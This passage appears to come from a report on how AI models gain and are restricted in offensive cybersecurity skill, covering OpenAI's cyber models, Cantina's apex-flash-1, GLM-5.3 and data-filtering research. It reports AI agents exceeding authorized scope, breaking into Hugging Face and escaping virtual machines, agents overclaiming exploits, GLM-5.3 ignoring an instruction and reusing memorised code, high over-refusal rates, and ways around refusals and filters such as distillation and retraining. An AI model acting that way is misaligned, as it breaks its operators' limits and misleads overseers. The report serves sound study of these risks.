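Switching off the outer checks gained only half a percentage point, so almost all the refusals on this test come from the model's own training. The test deliberately uses requests that Sol is likely to refuse, so Blue may make much more difference to ordinary defensive work. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused many requests, and OpenAI says researchers complained about this.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a complete macOS program that bypasses prompts from Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who has them may be able to get into their accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three refused. The request doesn't mention a client or permission, so the answer's safety depends entirely on whether OpenAI approved the right user.

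The test shows that the training changed what the model agrees to do, but it doesn't check whether the model's answers are correct. Measuring skill requires tasks where a program can check whether the attack worked.

### CyberGym and ExploitGym

CyberGym and ExploitGym are two such tests. In CyberGym, the model must reproduce a known flaw by making the vulnerable program fail in the way the flaw allows. ExploitGym also starts from a known flaw, but the model must turn it into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice. This is usually much harder because crashing the program is enough to prove the flaw exists, but not to exploit it. The model must control the failure precisely enough to take over the program, often despite protections designed to prevent that.

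In June the full GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym and 39.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 81.8 and 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5, according to Analytics Insight's *GPT 5.5 Cyber Debuts with Better Security Benchmark Results, Greater Defense Potential*. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* also reports a gain from 63.1 to 69.8 percent on SEC-bench Pro, another security test, and a CyberGym score of 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The added training made more difference to exploitation, where the score rose by half, because the base model could already reproduce most of the known flaws in CyberGym.

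CyberMaterial gives the same figures but attributes the lower ones to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, not to GPT-5.5. This may not change the conclusion much, since The Decoder describes the preview as mostly an attempt to cut unnecessary refusals. The lower-scoring model may also have refused some of the tasks, in which case part of the gain on ExploitGym reflects fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

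Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber build a fuzzing lab, which tests software with malformed input. OpenAI reports that this took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that the same work by hand would take at least several weeks. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), thought the model's usefulness in long jobs like this mattered more than its benchmark gains. Neither account compares GPT-5.5-Cyber with plain GPT-5.5 on the same job.

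### Mixed results for GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's August results give a clearer comparison between the specialized model and its base, and they are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. OpenAI attributes the second result to the specialized training. But Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, possibly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

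Sol also outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, where a model must build a full exploit for Chrome's V8 engine with more protections enabled and less information about the flaw than in ExploitGym. Sol used its tokens more efficiently within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when the limit was 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a fixed limit lowers its score more.

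The August model can still do difficult work. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape V8's heap sandbox, which is meant to contain such damage. The first flaw was in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into faster code, which skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers. As a result, an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could treat the position as valid and read or overwrite memory outside the list. The second flaw let the attacker escape the sandbox. Google rated the first flaw as high severity and has fixed it.

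*OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gave GPT-5.6-Cyber's ExploitGym score as 32.1 percent, below the 39.5 percent that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June. In a footnote to its August announcement, OpenAI writes that it ran every ExploitGym test with a new internal implementation, in isolated environments with tighter security and strict monitoring. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber under those conditions, so the new setup most likely lowered every model's score, though OpenAI does not say by how much. For the same reason, the 54.8 percent that Google reports for Gemini 4 Carbon can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures.

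### GPT-6 Cyber and its base model

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, one and a half times GPT-5.6-Cyber's score. It has a newer, much more capable base model as well as its own security training, so the comparison combines the effects of both. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for the two general-purpose models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but because Astra reached the same level without the specialized training, the higher rating alone does not show that the training had an effect.

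Comparisons between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are more informative. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports two:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| RemoteExploitBench, tasks completed | 0% (with Daybreak Blue, refused every task) | 95% |
| Web penetration testing, recall | 32% | 40.3% |

The RemoteExploitBench result is almost no evidence of how much skill the extra training added, because Astra never attempted the tasks. The web test is a better guide. Astra, which lacks the extra training, had about four-fifths of GPT-6 Cyber's recall, the share of the flaws present that a model found. Google measured a similar gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and its base model. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so the training seems to have added some skill, but much less than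 the RemoteExploitBench gap suggests.

A specialized model can soon fall behind newer general-purpose models, as Google's 3.8 Flash Cyber did. On November 17, twelve days after releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers successors to the Astra and Sol models.

### Flaws in Firefox and Linux

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla made those ratings itself, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from OpenAI. Earlier AI models had searched the same code. GPT-6 Cyber also identified 30 known problems that were more serious than Mozilla had thought. It proposed patches, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws.

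The Linux project was much larger. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched it in October:

1. A first group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that a user with few rights can reach, about 7 percent of the total.
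2. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them.
4. Exploit-writing agents attacked machines with standard protections and produced 1,169 working exploits that turned an ordinary user's rights into full control, called root.
5. OpenAI grouped the exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

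The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. The same system running on GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws. In a sample of the new exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside specialists they consulted had seen.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Without this check, the final count would have included flaws that the model had found but not exploited.

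NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Help Net Security reports that by the end of the ten-day project, Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws and people were reporting and discussing another 299 in public. These two groups add up to the remaining 360 flaws, or 38 percent of the total, so OpenAI appears to count them as already known. A further 43 had patches waiting in a staging area, but it is unclear how OpenAI counted those.

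The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing the trade publication CyberScoop, states that the owners of the affected software had patched all the flaws OpenAI found. This is very unlikely to be true of Linux. OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and ETV Bharat reported the day after the launch that work on other fixes was continuing. Until those flaws are fixed, anyone else who finds them can exploit them.

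### Staying within the authorized target

Penetration testers may attack only the systems their client has agreed to, so a model that works for them must leave other systems alone. OpenAI tests this with ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a chance to exploit a service outside the authorized scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited that service in 0.07 percent of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51 percent. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not exploit it in any run.

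OpenAI had good reason to work on this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, although GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved. Much of the improvement may again come from the base model. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a different test, also informed by the July incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

According to The Vanguard USA, the training of GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of the break-in. A model trained on one such scenario may behave better in similar tests than in an unfamiliar network. OpenAI also recommends that customers isolate the model and have people oversee high-risk work. But isolation can fail. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines and run code on the host computers.

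### What OpenAI discloses about the training data

OpenAI publishes far less about its training data than Cisco or the RedSage team. It describes the data behind the GPT-5.6 models only as "diverse datasets". Its August announcement says GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training to make it better at finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, and less likely to refuse requests. The announcement does not name the documents used, give the number of examples or explain how the training worked.

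OpenAI writes that the model improved on some specialized tasks "that we directly trained for", which suggests practice or worked examples rather than only more reading. The simulated break-in used for GPT-6 Cyber was certainly practice, though it trained restraint. CyberScoop reported that Daybreak customers can continue to opt out of having their use of the models go into training, which implies that OpenAI may train on the work of customers who don't. Records of professional penetration tests would be valuable attack data.

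None of this shows how much attack data OpenAI added, or whether the gains in exploitation came from new knowledge or from practice using what the base model already knew.

### Refusing instead of forgetting

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version of Astra will review code for security flaws but refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. Yet Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards. OpenAI has left the ability to write exploits in the general-purpose model, trained the model to refuse some uses of it, and built a more permissive version for vetted users.

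A developer who removed the knowledge would weaken both versions. Public users would get worse code reviews, since spotting a dangerous error requires some understanding of how an attacker would use it. The developer would also have to teach the subject again to build the specialist model. Removal might not work well either. The UK AI Security Institute sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

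Refusals leave the ability in the model, so a user who tricks Astra into complying, or an intruder who steals a Red customer's account, can make full use of it. With a successfully filtered model, the same person would still have to supply the missing knowledge. Another way around the restrictions is distillation, which means training a second model on the answers of the first. NDTV reports that OpenAI has seen groups trying this with its models. OpenAI would have no control over the second model.

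OpenAI's approach also depends on keeping the weights private. Otherwise outsiders could retrain Astra to stop refusing, as they do with open-weight models.

Anthropic likewise restricts access to its Claude Mythos models. Its Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined four flaws into one browser exploit. Anthropic hoped that restricting the model would give defenders a head start. But within a month, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The simulated network had no active defences, so the result doesn't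 show that either model could break into a well-defended company. But it does suggest that one developer's restrictions delay access to these capabilities only briefly when competitors are close behind.

### Defenders' complaints about the limits

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading AI models. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some researchers now object to Daybreak Blue in particular because they say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

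OpenAI's own figures support part of the complaint. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access refused 98 percent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and Astra with Blue access refused everything in RemoteExploitBench. Someone who has passed OpenAI's checks therefore still can't get a working exploit from Blue in many cases where a penetration tester would need one.

OpenAI responds by sending such work to Red. It argues that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from customer misuse and the models' own behaviour, and it considers Blue sufficient for most defenders. On November 5 it also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and promised them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. A $1 billion programme will subsidize access for government agencies and essential service providers with limited resources.

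This helps teams that can get approval for Red, but teams that are turned down or still waiting have only Blue. How far they fall behind attackers depends on how well the attackers' open-weight models can exploit flaws. An uncensored model that complies with every request but rarely produces a working exploit gives attackers a much smaller advantage than the complaint implies.

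## Cantina's apex-flash-1 and exploit training on open-weight models

A developer can make an open-weight model better at exploitation by having it practise on flawed software, without training it on more text about attacks. In October 2026 the security company Cantina and a partner, Yeta Labs, released apex-flash-1, which they had trained this way from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI restricts access to the cyber models it trained for similar tasks, but anyone can download apex-flash-1, and its MIT licence lets them modify or sell it.

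### How Cantina trained the model

Cantina used only 150 training tasks, built from 50 real vulnerabilities, according to Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), an article on an automated French news site. Each vulnerability appears in three versions. The model can read the program's source code in two of them and can only probe the running software in the third. Identity or permission flaws, which let someone do what only another user should be able to do, make up 72 percent of the cases. Another 18 percent are errors in accounting or numerical precision.

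A simple permission flaw shows how such a task can work. Suppose an online shop lets a customer view her own invoice, number 1041, but also shows her someone else's invoice, number 1042, if she changes the number in the web address. A developer can run a copy of the shop, put a secret word in the second invoice, and ask the model to read it. If the model reports the word, a checking program records a success. The model has to find the way in itself, so nobody has to write a tutorial on it.

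Cantina trained on such attempts with a form of RL called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model tries the same task several times, and a checker confirms whether each exploit worked. In the standard version of GRPO, training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − m) / s

In this formula, r is the attempt's reward (1 for success and 0 for failure), and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

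If all eight attempts fail, every r equals m and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO therefore needs either a model that already succeeds some of the time or tasks easy enough for the model to solve some of them at first.

GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion parameters, of which about 18 billion are active for any one token. Cantina used LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of added parameters, and also adjusted some of the original parameters directly. During training, the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, which lets a model read files, run commands and see the results.

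### Four more tasks out of 60

Cantina tested the model on 60 tasks made from 20 vulnerabilities that it had kept out of training. It ran each model once:

| Model | Tasks solved, of 60 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, the base model | 36 (60.0%) | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 (66.7%) | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5, "High" setting | 43 (71.7%) | $74.68 | $1.74 |

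The training added four tasks, or 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. If the 60 results for each model were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.600 × 0.400 / 60 + 0.667 × 0.333 / 60) ≈ 0.088

That is 8.8 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −11 to +24 points.

This calculation ignores that both models attempted the same tasks, which can make a comparison more precise. But even in the most favourable case, where apex-flash-1 solved every task the base model solved plus four more, the evidence would be weak. If the training had no effect and either model was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four tasks, apex-flash-1 would solve all four one time in 16.

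The tasks are also not independent, because each vulnerability appears three times and a model that solves one version will often solve the others. If the three results always agreed, 60 tasks would be no more informative than 20, and the standard error would rise to about 15 points. The four extra tasks could come from as few as two vulnerabilities.

Apex-flash-1 cost about half as much to run as its base model. The two are the same size, so apex-flash-1 probably reached its answers in fewer steps, though a few very long attempts could account for much of the difference in a single run. Cantina intends the model to carry out tasks assigned by a larger model, and low cost matters a good deal in that role.

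The base model solved nine-tenths as many tasks as apex-flash-1, which suggests that most of the ability was there before Cantina's training. Opus 5 solved the most tasks, even though Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks, but its three-task lead over apex-flash-1 is no more reliable than apex-flash-1's lead over the base model. Because the tasks come from real vulnerabilities, Z.ai's much larger training set may have included information about them, even though Cantina held them out of its own training.

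Running apex-flash-1 at full precision takes about 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a laptop has. Others have already made compressed versions. Unsloth, which makes tools for running models on smaller machines, offers a version of the base model that needs 102 gigabytes and keeps 71 percent of its accuracy by one measure. Cantina also released an experimental variant of apex-flash-1 with altered refusal behaviour, but did not test it separately, so the change's effect on the model's skill is unknown.

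### Practice without attack documents

As with the generated cipher puzzles, a text filter has no effect on this kind of training, because the model produces its own training material by attempting the task. Someone has to know about the flaw to build the task, but that knowledge can stay in the task's design. Alibaba also used RL for part of XekRung's training, but combined it with billions of tokens of security text.

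Z.ai's own models show how much can change after pretraining. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.ai wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes it. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including RL. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai trained it in longer and more varied task environments. Z.ai's reported scores, which My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* give between them, improved most on exploitation:

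| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building full exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

CNA notes that nobody had independently verified the results. If they are right, extra pretraining text cannot explain the improvement, because none was added. Post-training can include written examples as well as practice, so the scores don't prove that practice alone caused the improvement. Z.ai's announcement, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", reports that security skill grew faster than the company had expected. That suggests general practice at long programming jobs contributed, as Anthropic says it did for Opus 5.

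Z.ai's statement about the shared base does not apply to apex-flash-1. GLM-5.3-Flash has its own base, newly trained on 30 trillion tokens, according to Unsloth. Cantina also started from the finished model, after Z.ai's post-training. GLM-5.3-Flash's success on the 36 tasks it solved could therefore come from its pretraining, its post-training, or both.

Pentest-R1, a small model for penetration testing that Mayoral-Vilches discusses, offers a closer look at text and practice. Its developers turned more than 500 expert walkthroughs into about 14,000 short records, each containing a thought, a command and its result. They tried several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on them:

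| Training | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Imitating the records | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| RL on the records | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Imitation, RL on the records, then live practice on hacking contests | 24.2% | 15.0% |

Imitation alone produced no measurable gain. Reinforcement learning did better, but its first round used the same walkthroughs, so Pentest-R1 still relied on attack documents. Mayoral-Vilches credits imitation with 15 points of the final AutoPenBench score, because the score without it was 9.1 percent. By his description, however, that version also had no live practice, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. On Cybench, the whole gain is three of the 40 tasks.

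Pretraining still matters for a model that learns by practice. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model used code reconstructed from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this code provided an early clue, and sometimes it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that remembers the original program can notice the planted change. However, a filter for attack text would not remove the original program from the training data, because it is ordinary source code.

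Irregular then told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model still reproduced it. This behavior is a hazard when training relies on automatic checks. A checker that tests only the result gives the same reward whether or not the model broke the rules, and training on that reward can make rule-breaking more common.

OpenAI studied the misuse of this kind of training in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers acted as a capable attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at hacking contests, using RL in an environment where it could run code. The trained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level for cyber ability. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the models. The finding was about gpt-oss, though, and an attacker in late 2026 can start from a much stronger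 model.

### The CAI Dataset

Records of real security work are another source of training material that web filters don't cover. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, gives researchers a free program called CAI, which lets a language model run security tools. By default, the program sends Alias Robotics a log of every session, although users can turn this off. Each log contains the user's requests, the model's answers, and every command with its output, including failures.

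The CAI Dataset (May 2026) contains 14 months of these logs, totaling 18 terabytes. They cover 230,935 sessions and about 26 million prompts from users in 123 countries. Pattern matching classed 36.4 percent of the prompts as offensive and 4.4 percent as defensive, and found explicit attacker intent in 20.1 percent. The categories overlap, and pattern matching can't show whether a client gave permission. But the sessions are mostly not classroom work, since contest and training sites account for only about 0.7 percent of the web addresses that Alias Robotics could classify.

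Some of the use looks criminal. In one session of about an hour and a half, a user directed the model through every stage of an attack on an outside application, from mapping it to leaving a backdoor. The prompts mention stolen keys and keeping access "even after the engagement ends". Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed the session from these prompts, which don't show how much of the attack worked.

The CAI program is open source, but the dataset is not public. Partners and customers get it in portions of 10, 1,000 and 200,000 records. Users pasted passwords or access keys into 1,059 of the sessions, which is one reason for caution, and the company recommends removing these before training.

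Mayoral-Vilches suggests using the logs as examples to imitate and their outcomes, such as a captured flag, as rewards for RL. He doesn't measure how much either would help. He argues that the dataset is needed because the shortage of expert records is what holds security models back, and that it is safe because gathering the records in one place doesn't change what anyone is capable of. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the first is true, whoever obtains the records gains something, which is a reason to restrict access, as the company does.

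Training on session logs also has a technical drawback, because the model can come to depend on the software in which people recorded them. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of 16 environments in which models trained on such logs did much worse after small changes to how they called their tools. Cantina used RL rather than recorded sessions, but it trained apex-flash-1 entirely in Codex, so the model's performance in other agent software is worth testing separately.

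### Z.ai's "open shield"

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it first offered the model through its own services and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. CNA reports that Z.ai also added screening for risky requests, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

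Most of these measures work only on Z.ai's servers. The refusal training is also present in the downloaded weights, but it had no visible effect in Irregular's outside test, where the downloaded model refused none of 13 simulated attack scenarios. The scenarios may have looked like authorized testing, which Z.ai wanted to allow. Even so, the two weeks gave the partners time to examine the model but did little to protect everyone else afterwards.

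Z.ai says the release helps defenders. It wrote that an open world has open attack surfaces and "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, many of whom could not get access to a model like Mythos. Working with Chinese security teams, it had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Only 53 were public at the time of the announcement, and Z.ai notified the affected projects about the rest. An intruder could use the same model to find the undisclosed vulnerabilities before they are fixed.

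Hugging Face provides the best example in Z.ai's favour. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate because US models had refused to help. An investigator has to show a model the intruder's commands and ask what they do, and safeguards can mistake this for an attack. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 itself, so it did not depend on another company's rules during the emergency.

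OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view three days after Z.ai's announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes him as warning that open-weight models with security skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own models. But the risk is real. Axios reports that in the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at Dream, the company behind MiST, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

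### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 are roughly consistent with this. The model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three it moved between machines in a simulated network and repaired its own scripts when they failed. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress. OpenAI released it in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

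The gap depends heavily on the task. Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code, tested GLM-5.2 on permission flaws like the invoice example. With a plain prompt, GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39 percent, against 37 percent for the best Claude model in Anthropic's coding software, and cost about an eighth as much. Yet Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that detection had never set Mythos apart. On turning a suspicion into a working exploit, he said, "nothing open-weight is close to that". The later GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap, but on Z.ai's own figures it still completed only about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos 5.

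In the autumn, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and had them adapt it to a differently configured server in an isolated environment. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that both closed models succeeded, Claude Mythos 5.1 within about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol within about six. Of the three open-weight models, GLM-5.3 had not succeeded on the remote server after more than 20 hours, and the other two failed at the first step. This was one test of one exploit, but the task resembles what an intruder has to do after a flaw becomes public. Hacktron thinks attackers had not used this exploit widely partly because it is difficult to adapt to each target.

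Open-weight models generally did better than closed ones in a test that the Israeli company A Security published in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two models that had failed at Hacktron's first step, found 93 percent of the planted flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 percent, and the other closed models found fewer. A Security generated the web applications for the test, so no model could have memorized them. Each application had only 14 flaws, so 93 and 86 percent differ by one flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test did not include Mythos.

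A Security's test gave every model a list of leads to follow up as part of a system of four agents, whereas Hacktron's required one long piece of work in which an early failure ended the attempt. Open-weight models appear to have nearly caught up on short, well-defined searches but to be further behind on difficult exploits. An attacker with many possible targets may not need difficult exploits. That attacker could also make far more attempts for the same money with DeepSeek, which cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

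## The Deep Ignorance experiment and the cost of adding removed data back

The developers of Foundation-Sec-8B, RedSage and MiST added security text to base models that already had substantial knowledge of security. The best evidence on how such training would work with a model that had no prior exposure to the subject comes from biology. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, a team led by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with and without text relevant to biological weapons, then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models.

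### What the filter removed

The team measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. One question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. WMDP-Bio's makers also collected 24,453 research papers on the same topics, including the papers behind the questions.

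The keyword list came from these papers and had 6,178 terms. In testing, it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong filter used only this list. It removed 8.42 percent of the 410 million web pages used for most of the pretraining and 9.36 percent of the documents in the final stage, which had 50 billion tokens and included extra science and worked instructions. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way but sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 percent. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with a little text repeated for the filtered models to make up the difference.

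Even with the classifier, some of the weak filter's removals were odd. It removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. It also removed a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering, although the team had deliberately left security knowledge in the models by using text on offensive security to teach the classifier what to keep.

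### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent, when random guessing would get 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions:

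| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. They stayed 9 to 10 points above chance on multiple choice, either because some knowledge got through the filter or because good guessing still works on the remaining questions. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores, since the unfiltered and weakly filtered models both gained about two points when the team trained them on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice documents.

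O'Brien and colleagues observed no overall loss of general ability, although the strongly filtered model averaged half a point less than the unfiltered one and scored 1.7 points less on MMLU. The weakly filtered model averaged more than the unfiltered one, mainly because it scored higher on one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. Differences this small could easily come from chance or from the documents that replaced the deleted ones.

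However, the models were weak. The unfiltered one scored 52.8 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, while the chat version of Llama 3.1-8B, a similar-sized model trained on far more text, scored 72.4 percent. A stronger filtered model might learn a missing subject faster because it would have better reading comprehension.

### Retraining on the removed subject

Next, the team simulated an attacker who downloads a filtered model and tries to restore the removed knowledge. They trained the models on the 24,453 papers, going through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. Each step updated the parameters using 16 passages. The team ran the attack four times, twice on all the parameters and twice with LoRA. The papers included the sources of the test questions, so an attacker could hardly have chosen better text.

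O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack through all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any retraining, but even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

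O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run thousands, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that real weapons information would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

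That obstacle is much smaller in security. RedSage's developers have published their training data, Trend Micro has released Primus, and a classifier to find more takes little compute to train. An attacker retraining a filtered model on security could download most of the text in an afternoon.

### Giving the model the missing text

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt without changing the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the biology papers. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, since they could still read about facts they hadn't learned in training.

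Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using biology text in the prompt. Models with both safeguards also resisted several other attacks better. But when the team retrained the models on the papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

The researchers also tried training models on false information about the subject, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This training gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the models still learned enough of the vocabulary from the false documents to guess better.

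O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could look up the same information directly, so a model that needs the text supplied may add little danger. This is a reasonable point about a model that answers questions, but it is less convincing for a security agent, which can read a public write-up of a flaw, adapt the commands to a particular server and run them. The person directing the agent might not have been able to adapt or run the commands, even with the write-up.

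The same weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could filter the training data and then connect the model to a database of the removed material for trusted users only, without training a second model.

### Comparison with Cisco's and RedSage's training

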